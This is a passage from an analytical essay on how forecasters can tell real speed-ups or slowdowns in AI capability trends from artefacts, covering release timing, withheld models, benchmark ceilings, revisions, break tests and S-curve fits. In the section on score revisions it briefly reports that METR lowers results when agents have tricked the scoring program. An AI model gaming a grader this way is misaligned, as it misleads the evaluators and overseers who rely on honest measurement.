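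Launches that fall a few weeks apart look like a speed-up with a lull on either side. After the 104-day gap that followed o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 arrived 16 days apart. Over several years such clusters have little effect on the slope, but they cause false alarms of both slowdowns and speed-ups.

The choice of date also changes where lulls and jumps appear. Epoch AI lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. If we use the release date, o3 is part of the quick recovery after the 104-day gap. If we use the publication date, and assume that the December version was equally good, o3 would have beaten o1 by more than 4 points after only three days, and a longer gap of 172 days would have followed before the next record, o3-pro.

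A company can also withhold a model from the public. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access, because it judged that the software industry first needed to prepare for the model's skill at finding security flaws, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join them. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

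Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, became publicly available on 9 June, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. That was 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Mythos Preview isn't in Epoch AI's September table, so a forecaster using the table would have missed whatever progress it represented until Fable 5 came out. Withholding a model makes the public frontier look slower at first, and its later release can then look like a jump.

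A constant delay between internal and public models moves the whole trend line later without changing its slope. A growing delay lowers the slope. If the true slope is s and the delay grows by g years each year, the public slope is

s × (1 − g).

If the delay grew by two months a year, for example, an internal pace of 14 points a year would appear as 11.7. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster and can hide a real slowdown. A company with six months of unreleased progress could keep its public models on trend for six months after its research had stalled. A forecaster who sees only public releases can't tell how much unreleased progress a company has.

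Evaluation also adds a delay. Epoch AI doesn't give a model an ECI score until it has results on at least four benchmarks, so the most recent weeks of the chart may be missing models that are already public. This can make the time since the last record look longer than it is. Scores reported by developers can instead overstate progress, since a company may publish only its best results. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but if a new model's early score relies on results its developer chose to publish, the model may set a record that it loses once more results are in.

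### How to recover the missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to include the scores of models that did not set a record. In July 2026, for instance, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.9 points below the ECI record and 2.1 points below the trend line, but a chart of records leaves it out. Including every release from the leading developers would also bring back the small, cheap models that distort a trend, so the forecaster has to decide which releases were attempts at the frontier, preferably before seeing their scores.

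When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, it prepared the data in four ways:

- "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release) keeps only the records.
- "Named releases" keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records, and drops minor variants.
- "Daily max" gives every day the best score available at that time.
- "Daily interpolated" draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day.

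Counting named releases is more useful for detecting a slowdown because it includes models that failed to set a record. But companies choose the names, and if one reserved its main version numbers for large advances, the average numbered release would improve even if research continued at the same pace. This dataset also leaves out developers such as xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies, so it could miss a record from one of them.

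The daily maximum takes periods without a new record into account, because a flat stretch counts for as many days as it lasts. But it also rises when companies merely release more often. With a record every 53 days and a steady slope of 14 points a year, the daily maximum is on average about 1 point below the underlying trend. If records came twice as often along the same trend, it would be only half a point below, which would look like half a point of extra progress.

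Interpolation fixes this by connecting the records directly, so extra records along the same line change nothing. But the line needs a record at both ends, so interpolation gives no values after the latest record, when a slowdown might be under way. Both daily methods also generate many values from few records. The 13 reasoning records yield more than 600 daily values, and a test that treated these as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI allowed for this by removing whole blocks of days, rather than single days, when it checked how stable its daily results were.

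Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four datasets. This agreement is more reassuring about the speed-up Epoch AI was looking for than about a current slowdown, because the datasets differ most in how they treat a final period with no record-breaking models.

Another option is to follow each developer separately. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic beat its own best ECI score nine times, counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only Fable 5 also set an overall record. Separate series include the other eight models, but they also have longer gaps between records. Google DeepMind's best score didn't improve for 175 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, while the overall frontier rose by more than 6 points. A stall at one company is weak evidence of a general stall, and tracking several companies creates more chances for a false alarm.

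The most complete method is to write a likelihood that includes both the records and the lack of new ones. Each record contributes the probability density of its score, and each failed attempt contributes the probability of a score below the record. The forecaster also multiplies by the probability that no attempt would have appeared since the last release.

Suppose a new flagship model fails to beat the current record when the old trend line is 2 points above that record. With the ECI's scatter of 1.16 points, this would happen about 4% of the time if the old trend still held, and half the time if the frontier had stalled at the level of the record. Knowing only that the model fell short therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of a stall. If no company had released a flagship model, the lack of a new record might not favour a stall at all. The method therefore depends on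 estimates of how often companies try for the record and how often they withhold the result. Public data are least informative about how often they withhold it.

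## How saturated benchmarks imitate a slowdown and blur a jump

Benchmark scores can mislead even when companies publish every serious attempt at the record. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they rise less and less as models approach the top, and steady progress starts to look like a slowdown. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score too high for it to distinguish them. Saturation also hides speed-ups, more than it hides stalls.

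### How a ceiling bends a steady trend

Suppose capability rises by 3 points a quarter, and a benchmark of 100 questions has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 1/3. The ECI's logistic curve would give the following expected scores for the best model over time.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 141 | 144 | 147 | 150 | 153 | 156 | 159 | 162 |
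| Score (%) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| Gain (percentage points) | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Between the fifth quarter and the eighth, the quarterly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 3, although capability keeps growing at the same pace. Someone who saw only the first four quarters would wrongly infer an acceleration, because the gains grow from 7 points to 23.

Suppose the pace really does change after the seventh quarter, when the score is 95%. If it doubles, the next model scores 99% instead of 98%, a difference of about one question. If progress stalls, the next model scores 95% instead of 98%, or about three questions fewer. After the fourth quarter, when the score was 50%, the next model would have answered 15 more questions correctly with a doubling and 23 fewer with a stall.

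The flattening also makes estimates of capability less certain and their error ranges lopsided. If a model answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, a 95% interval for its capability extends 1.2 points in each direction. If it answers 98 correctly, the interval runs from 3.4 points below the estimate to 5.4 above, because models with very different capabilities are all expected to get nearly perfect scores. With 100 correct answers, the interval has no upper limit.

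### Where stitching benchmarks together stops working

Adding a harder benchmark solves the problem for a while. Suppose a second benchmark has the same slope and a difficulty of 162. As capability rises from 159 to 165, the first score rises only from 95% to 99%, but the second rises from 27% to 73%. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks determine the difference between the two difficulties, and the fitted capabilities rise in a straight line again. The ECI does this with dozens of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the method gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks.

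This works only as long as someone keeps building benchmarks that the best models can't yet solve. For its indices of single fields, such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. Its general index requires four results but sets no such range, so a model can get a score even if most of its results are close to the ceiling. Its score then depends on the few hard benchmarks that remain. If those are mostly about programming, a model that is unusually good at programming will look like a jump in general capability.

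Errors in a benchmark lower the maximum achievable score, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose 8% of the questions have a wrong answer key, so that even a perfect model scores 92%. On the benchmark above, the formula places a model scoring 92% at 7.3 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is. A series of improving models would cluster at that value and appear to have stalled. Flaws of some kind seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

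### How the time horizon hit its ceiling

METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the longest tasks in the suite set one in practice. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That left few tasks for finding the length at which the model would fail more often than it succeeded. The long tasks were also more likely than shorter ones to have human times that were guessed rather than measured.

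This left the 12-hour estimate with a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from 1.2 doublings below the estimate to 2.5 above it. At one doubling every four months, the model could have been almost five months behind the point estimate or almost ten months ahead of it. An interval this wide can't rule out the old pace or a jump far larger than the one that startled forecasters.

METR (2026) had anticipated the problem in a progress report that February, explaining that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less and that it had to build much longer ones. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added its warning about values above 16 hours, along with an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.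 From then until November, the chart could hardly have distinguished a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon.

The longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 restored some of that range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So the old suite's ceiling had not been hiding a slowdown. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is well above the 24 hours that Cotra predicted in January for the end of the year, but below Cotra's March guess of 100 hours. The new suite has different tasks, so it doesn't test either forecast exactly.

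Measurement will probably get harder again. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the amount of expert time needed. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task in the earlier suite. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and a suite needs many such tasks.

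Much long work also has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. A measured speed-up in tasks with checkable answers may therefore not extend to other work.

Cotra also questions whether the time horizon would remain a useful measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Several people can share a month-long software project, and most projects that take years consist of many smaller ones. If agents could do every part and coordinate the whole, they could make progress on projects of any length, and their time horizon might rise sharply after only a modest gain in ability. Cotra expects that this wouldn't fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

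### Why the ECI's uncertainty leans upwards

The band around the ECI's trend also extends further up than down. For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 168.8 and the band at 165.2 to 175.0. An upward surprise had to be 1.7 times as large as a downward one to fall outside the band, or about five months of progress compared with three.

Epoch AI treats the scatter of records around the line as symmetrical, so the skew must come from the 500 refits of the index. Ceiling effects are a likely cause, since near-perfect scores put a much tighter lower bound than upper bound on a model's ability.

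The way Epoch AI fixes the scale probably contributes as well, because it measures every later model against the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a refit shortens that distance by 20%, a model above GPT-5 moves 25% further from GPT-5, while lengthening the distance by 20% moves the model only 17% closer. A trend 18.8 points above GPT-5 would therefore move up 4.7 points or down 3.1.

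The individual scores fit this account. All seven records after GPT-5 in Epoch AI's September table have intervals that extend further above the score than below it, though often only slightly. The intervals also get wider as the frontier moves away from GPT-5, from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

The band is evidence against a general rule that forecasters sometimes follow, that good results are inherently stronger evidence than disappointing ones. The opposite rule would also be wrong, because at the start of the reasoning trend, in September 2024, the band extended 4.0 points down and only 3.3 up.

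Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much the skew can matter. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced the model's score of 174 in November and called it higher than the trend would have predicted. On the release date, 9 November, the trend stood at 167.9 and the upper edge of the September band at about 173.9, so a record 6 points above the trend was almost exactly at the edge. An equally large shortfall would have been more than 2 points below the band's lower edge. The skew therefore makes a shortfall easier to detect than a jump of the same size, but a chart of records would never have shown this one, because a score of about 162 was below the existing record.

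### Whether a constant pace means anything

The analysis so far assumes that a point on the ECI is equally large everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI justifies this assumption. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Benchmarks can show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but not by how much.

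How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on the unit. The horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis considers the comparison in hours absurd and suspects that the time humans need for a task simply grows exponentially with its difficulty.

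The ECI's equal steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, with only the position and steepness differing between benchmarks. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all share that shape. If the shapes can differ, the same scores are compatible with a rise that is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

Some statements about pace survive this objection. Let C be capability on the ECI's scale, and let y = g(C) be any smooth rescaling on which better models still score higher. Then

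dy/dt = g′(C) × dC/dt.

If capability stalls, dC/dt is zero and so is dy/dt, so the stall shows up in any unit. If the pace suddenly doubles, g′(C) is the same just before and after, so the slope of y doubles too. Gradual changes are harder to interpret because g′(C) can change a lot over two years, and a gentle bend in the trend may then reflect only the choice of unit.

A sharp break could still be an artefact if the scale itself has a kink. Lewis suggests that both main metrics have one near the 2024 frontier. Many benchmarks released from 2024 on test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis also finds that these newer benchmarks are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's suite is similarly divided, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones.

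Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because small gains in per-step reliability compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement adds a single percentage point. If a metric doesn't fully correct for this difference, steady progress will look faster once frontier models are measured on long tasks instead of short ones. Two metrics that both speed up in 2024 would then share this distortion, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

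The ECI estimates each benchmark's steepness, so steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't produce a speed-up. Lewis accepts this but points out that the correction again relies on all the curves having the same shape. For the time horizon, however, correcting for the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would tend to make the later speed-up larger. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes, so the models that followed it could double theirs with small gains in ability, while later doublings took larger gains.

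Epoch AI found no speed-up on a fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Lewis thinks this fits the artefact theory, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and so has no seam. Epoch AI offers two other explanations. It had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably, and companies had not focused their recent training on tasks of that format. The three measures that did speed up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and training has been most intensive, so on this account the speed-up is real but may be limited to such areas.

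In the comments on Lewis's post, a reader proposed three tests that might settle the matter. Epoch AI could refit the index with other curves, score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or let a benchmark's steepness depend on whether it came before or after the model. Lewis expected the speed-up to remain under other curves and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks, but would not count either result as confirmation. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence against it. Lewis also conceded that the most important abilities may depend more on reasoning at higher levels, in which case the newer benchmarks would be measuring the right thing.

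The dispute is mostly about 2024. A boundary between task sets that frontier models crossed that year can't explain a new change of pace two years later, but a new boundary could. METR's change of tasks in November 2026 may have created one, so a change of pace that begins then deserves extra suspicion.

A break can also appear in one kind of metric but not in another. In late 2026, OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, departed from their earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that could explain the difference. They suggest that models vary in how well they use additional output, so a model could improve at predicting text without improving as much at problems it works through at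 length.

### Whether revisions run mostly upwards

There are good reasons to expect a new model's first score to rise. The score reflects one set-up, and people may later find better instructions, better tools or a more suitable limit on the model's output. METR tries to do some of this tuning in advance by using a small group of practice tasks to choose a set-up. Adding harder tasks can also raise a score that the old test's ceiling had held down. If revisions were mostly upwards, the latest point on a chart would usually be too low, and the trend would usually seem to be slowing at the end.

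Revisions so far have gone both ways. METR checks whether agents have tricked the scoring program, and lowers their results if they have. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical error that had inflated its estimates. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A 20% fall is only a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress, but because the correction mainly affected the newest models, it also made recent progress look slower.

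Two months earlier, METR's previous extension of its suite had changed the estimated pace in the other direction. *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's old estimate. Part of that difference comes from comparing recent years with a longer period.

Many possible revisions would shift the horizons of old and new models together. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47% but barely change the doubling time. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Such changes matter for judging whether AI has reached a 24-hour horizon, but they have little bearing on whether progress has slowed.

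The ECI's largest recent revision also changed scores fairly evenly. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its statistical model with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about 1 point on average. That is less than a month of progress at the trend's pace, but ten times the margin by which Fable 5.2 cleared the September band.

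The new method also estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters can use these probabilities to give less weight to doubtful records.

Forecasters can guard against revisions by saving each score as first published and fitting trends to those first scores. If first scores tend to be too low, those of earlier models were too low as well, so the trend already reflects the bias. Comparing a new model's first score with its predecessors' revised scores would tend to create an apparent slowdown that disappears a few months later.

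## How few data points limit what a trend can show

The detection delays calculated so far assume that the forecaster knows the old trend line. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from a dozen or so records. Those records are enough to estimate the slope of a straight line fairly well, but not to show whether the trend is straight, exactly when it broke, or where it will level off.

### How precisely a few records fix a slope

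If a forecaster fits a line to n scores at times t₁ to tₙ, with scatter σ and average time t̄, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

For n records spaced h years apart, the sum of the squared deviations of their dates from the mean date is h²·n(n² − 1)/12. Doubling the number of records therefore cuts the standard error of the trend's slope by a factor of about 2.8, because there are more scores and they cover a longer period.

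A forecast for a new score at time t has a standard error of

σ × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

The 1 stands for the new score's own scatter, the 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

The table applies both formulas to the ECI, with a scatter of 1.16 points and a record every 53 days. The ranges are 95% intervals, with a larger multiplier for shorter series because having fewer scores also makes the estimate of the scatter less precise.

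| Records | Slope (points a year) | Next record (points) | Record a year after the last (points) | Change in slope if the last score were 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±8.1 | ±5.3 | ±11.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | ±3.0 | ±3.6 | ±5.5 | 1.7 |
| 13 | ±1.3 | ±3.0 | ±3.6 | 0.7 |

With five records, a fitted slope of 14 points a year could be anything from 6 to 22, a range that includes both a halving and a 50% increase. With 13 records, the slope is much better known, and one surprising model changes it little. Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend, but adding its score alone to the 13 records would raise the slope by only about 1.4 points a year. Todd also writes of an earlier release, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a single data point has little effect on the best-guess trend.

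### Whether surprises fade or last

The table assumes that each record scatters independently around a fixed line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested another model, a random walk with drift, on the costs of 53 technologies. In this model, each step starts where the last one ended and moves the metric by an average amount plus some noise. A lucky step therefore raises all later values too.

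The two models give different forecasts after a jump. After Fable 5.2, the fixed line would predict about 170 for a comparable AI model 53 days later, because most of the 6 points count as luck under that model. The random walk would predict about 176.

The random walk also makes the future much less certain. If each step has a standard deviation of K and the forecaster has seen m steps, the variance of a forecast τ steps ahead is

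K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The first term is future noise, which would remain even if the drift were known exactly. The second is uncertainty about the drift. If the gains between ECI records have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same 13 records give a slope of 14 ± 7 points a year instead of 14 ± 1.3, and a forecast for a year ahead is accurate to within about 12 points instead of 3.6.

Thirteen records are too few to show which model is right. Farmer and Lafond found that most of their technology cost series, often only 15 or 20 points long, were far too short for the standard test. They instead pooled the technologies, made forecasts at each date using only earlier data, and compared those forecasts with what happened. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed line, especially over short periods. Costs aren't benchmark scores, but the result is a reason to distrust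 the narrow intervals in the table. Some of the ECI's scatter is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next AI model, so the truth is probably somewhere between the random walk and the fixed line.

### The cost of searching for the breakpoint

A forecaster who suspects a change of pace usually doesn't know when it happened, so the natural approach is to test every date for a break and keep the strongest result. The more dates the forecaster tests, the more likely one is to look like a break by chance.

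Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how much stricter the test has to be. The test statistic is roughly the square of the estimated change divided by its standard error. In a later correction, Andrews (2003) recalculated the thresholds with 100,000 simulations. For a 5% false alarm rate they are:

| Dates tested | One parameter may change | Two parameters may change |
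|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 70% of the sample | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% of the sample | 9.71 | 12.80 |

When one parameter may change, searching the middle 70% of the data for the date of the change means that the estimated change has to be 2.9 standard errors from zero, instead of the 1.9 required when the date is chosen in advance. Searching while keeping the test statistic's fixed-date threshold of 3.79 would produce far more than 5% false alarms, since even a 10% rate requires a threshold of 7.12.

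By the formulas given earlier, the higher threshold would require about 70% more records to establish a small lasting jump, but only about 20% more time to establish a change of slope. Detecting a halving of the ECI's slope would take about seven months instead of six. These figures are rough because Andrews's thresholds are for long series without a trend.

The search also leaves out both ends of the sample, where one side of the break would have too few observations for an estimate. According to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs these tests, Andrews recommends leaving out 15% at each end unless there is a reason to use another figure. For the ECI's 635 days of reasoning records, this excludes the last 95 days, the period forecasters care about most. If the pace changed on the day of the last record, the test couldn't include that date until almost four months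 later. With four years of data, the excluded period at each end would be seven months. A longer history makes the old trend clearer, but under this rule it also moves the most recent testable date further into the past.

### Tests for a break near the end

*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) presents a method for testing whether the last few observations, or even just the last one, fit the earlier relationship. The forecaster measures how badly the latest m observations fit, does the same for blocks of m consecutive observations in the earlier data, and checks whether the latest block fits unusually badly. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, because the earlier data show how large ordinary deviations are.

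The method needs a long, stable history. With 13 ECI records, the forecaster can compare the latest deviation with 12 earlier ones. Even if the trend hasn't changed, the latest will be the largest of the 13 about 8% of the time, so no result can meet a 5% standard. Meeting that standard would take 19 earlier records. At one record every 53 days, the trend would have to hold for another year before the test could detect a change at that standard, and longer for a test of the last three records together.

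A long history solves only part of the problem. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that these tests are not consistent, meaning their power doesn't approach 100% as the sample grows. A century of earlier data would make the old trend almost certain, but it wouldn't add to the two records after a break. Forecasters of productivity and temperature have the same difficulty, despite their much longer series.

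Finding a break is also easier than telling what kind it is. With three evenly spaced records after a break, the standard error of the new slope is 5.7 points a year. That is too large to tell whether the slope after a jump stayed at 14 points a year or rose to 20. With five records, the standard error falls to 2.5.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew a chart of Anthropic's models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with several different trend lines. The user accepted METR's case against a jump alone, but found that a jump at the first Mythos model fit the data quite well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. A straight line has two parameters, and this kind of break adds three more: the date of the jump, its size and the new slope.

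### Why a curve about to flatten looks like one that isn't

Many growth processes follow an S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and m the midpoint, when y is half of L. Long before the midpoint, this is nearly the same as

y ≈ L·e^(−km)·e^(kt).

Early data on a logistic curve determine the growth rate k and the product L·e^(−km), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint m separately. A high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

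When a logistic curve has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, it is exactly that fraction below the exponential it started on. At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%. A forecaster who doesn't know the true growth rate will miss most of that shortfall, because an exponential with a slightly longer doubling time fits the data almost as well.

The table shows two invented paths for the time horizon, in hours. One is an S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours and an early doubling time of 4 months. The other is the exponential that best fits the S-curve's first five values, and it doubles every 4.1 months.

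| Months from now | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 | +24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 0.83 | 1.64 | 3.24 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 21.8 | 36.9 | 56.5 | 105 |
| Exponential | 0.84 | 1.64 | 3.20 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 23.8 | 46.5 | 90.9 | 677 |

Over the past 16 months, the exponential and the S-curve never differ by more than 2%. After another year the exponential is 1.6 times as high as the S-curve, and after two years it is more than six times as high. A single estimate as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings on the lower side, and the gap between the curves takes almost a year to get that large. An S-curve with a lower ceiling would fit nearly as well. One that levels off at only 60 hours, with the same early doubling time and the same value today, stays within 4% of an exponential over the five past points.

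On a log scale, the slope of an S-curve has fallen by half when the curve reaches its midpoint, which gives some warning of a slowdown. But the slope falls gradually, and in this example the midpoint is still almost 13 months away.

### What epidemic forecasts show

During the first wave of COVID-19, forecasters had daily data and a well-understood mechanism, and still couldn't predict the peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitted a model to Spain's case numbers. People in the model go into confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so the share outside eventually settles at p/(p + q). The epidemic shrinks only if

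R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1,

where R₀ is the number of people each case would infect without confinement. Otherwise it goes on growing exponentially, only more slowly.

The curve bends downwards whether or not a peak is coming, so the bend doesn't show that one is. With Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model fitted the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the measures in force would produce a peak at all. The 95% band for later cases ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, which Castro and colleagues think may have helped, so the peak doesn't simply show that the forecast was bad. Even with data from after the peak, the date when cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

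More accurate data wouldn't have solved the problem. The preprint of the same study, *Predictability* (2020), includes a test on artificial case numbers without errors. Confinement alone would never have stopped the artificial epidemic, although its daily growth rate would eventually fall to about one-eighteenth of the initial value. The fit still gave a 3% chance that confinement would stop it, and a wide range of possible paths. Including more days in the fit didn't always reduce the uncertainty.

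Turning points are easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* describes a method that could have detected the two slowdowns in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak 10 and 7 days after they happened, and the renewed rise between them after 5 days. This is consistent with slowdowns being harder to detect, but three turning points of different sizes can't establish that.

An epidemic runs out of people to infect, but nobody knows what the ceiling on AI capabilities is or whether current methods are near it. AI forecasters also get only about seven ECI records a year, while epidemic forecasters get a new count every day.

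### Whether to continue the line or damp it

If the data can't show when a trend will end, the forecaster needs a default. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues for assuming that the trend will continue. Every exponential must flatten eventually, but forecasters tend to expect this too early. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Year after year, official forecasts showed new solar installations leveling off, but they kept growing. An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026 also failed at the next release.

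For a process nobody understands, the essay proposes Lindy's law: a trend that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within the next x years is then

x / (T + x).

Counting from 2019 gives AI's trend a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The examples are a selection of famous mistakes, so they can't show how often trends flatten when predicted. The essay does include one trend that flattened, the airspeed record. The essay's estimate also depends on the starting date, which it sets at the last time the trend changed shape. The ECI's slope roughly doubled in September 2024, and using that date gives a 47% chance of another change within two years, although that change could be another speed-up.

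The case for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which many methods forecast the same large collection of series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed multiplying the trend b by a factor φ below 1 at each step, so that the forecast h steps ahead is

current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ).

On the 1,001 series of an early forecasting competition, a damped trend was more accurate than a straight-line trend, particularly for forecasts far ahead. Later reviews called the damped trend the benchmark for other methods to beat.

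With damping of φ = 0.9 per record, the ECI would rise by 9.7 points over the next seven records, about a year, instead of 14.4 without damping. Over two years it would rise by 14.3 points instead of 28.8, and it could never gain more than 18.5.

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. The best fit had a damped trend or drift in 84% of the series with one way of setting the starting values and in 70% with another. In annual series the shares were lower, at 71% and 57%. With the second way of setting the starting values, the most common best fit for annual series was a random walk with undamped drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs.

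The M3 series mostly come from business and economics, and few resemble a technology improving exponentially. Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs are closer to the AI case. Some of their 53 trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This favours damping the trend only slightly when forecasting a year or two ahead, though costs are only a rough analogy for AI capabilities.

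A forecaster can use both defaults by continuing the line for the median forecast and damping the average one, unless a speed-up seems about as likely as a slowdown. In one of Gardner and McKenzie's models, φ is the chance that the current trend survives each step. Lindy's law also gives a survival chance, so it implies some damping too. If AI's trend has lasted seven years and would stall completely when it ends, the average forecast is 12% below a straight-line rise over two years and 25% below it over five. The median forecast over two years stays on the line because the trend will most likely last that long.

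### How compute can warn of a slowdown

Information from outside a data series can stabilize a forecast when more curve fitting cannot. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data went slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes become scarce in May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing it at a plausible date let the estimates stabilize earlier.

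The best candidate for an early sign of a slowdown in AI is compute, the amount of computation that companies use to develop models. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a slowdown in compute may be visible long before it affects benchmark scores.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this link in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
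2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates. That requires a fixed percentage increase in effective compute to produce a fixed percentage increase in the horizon.

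Together these give

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves as well. Adding human researchers, whose number keeps growing, changes this only slightly, to a drop of about 45%.

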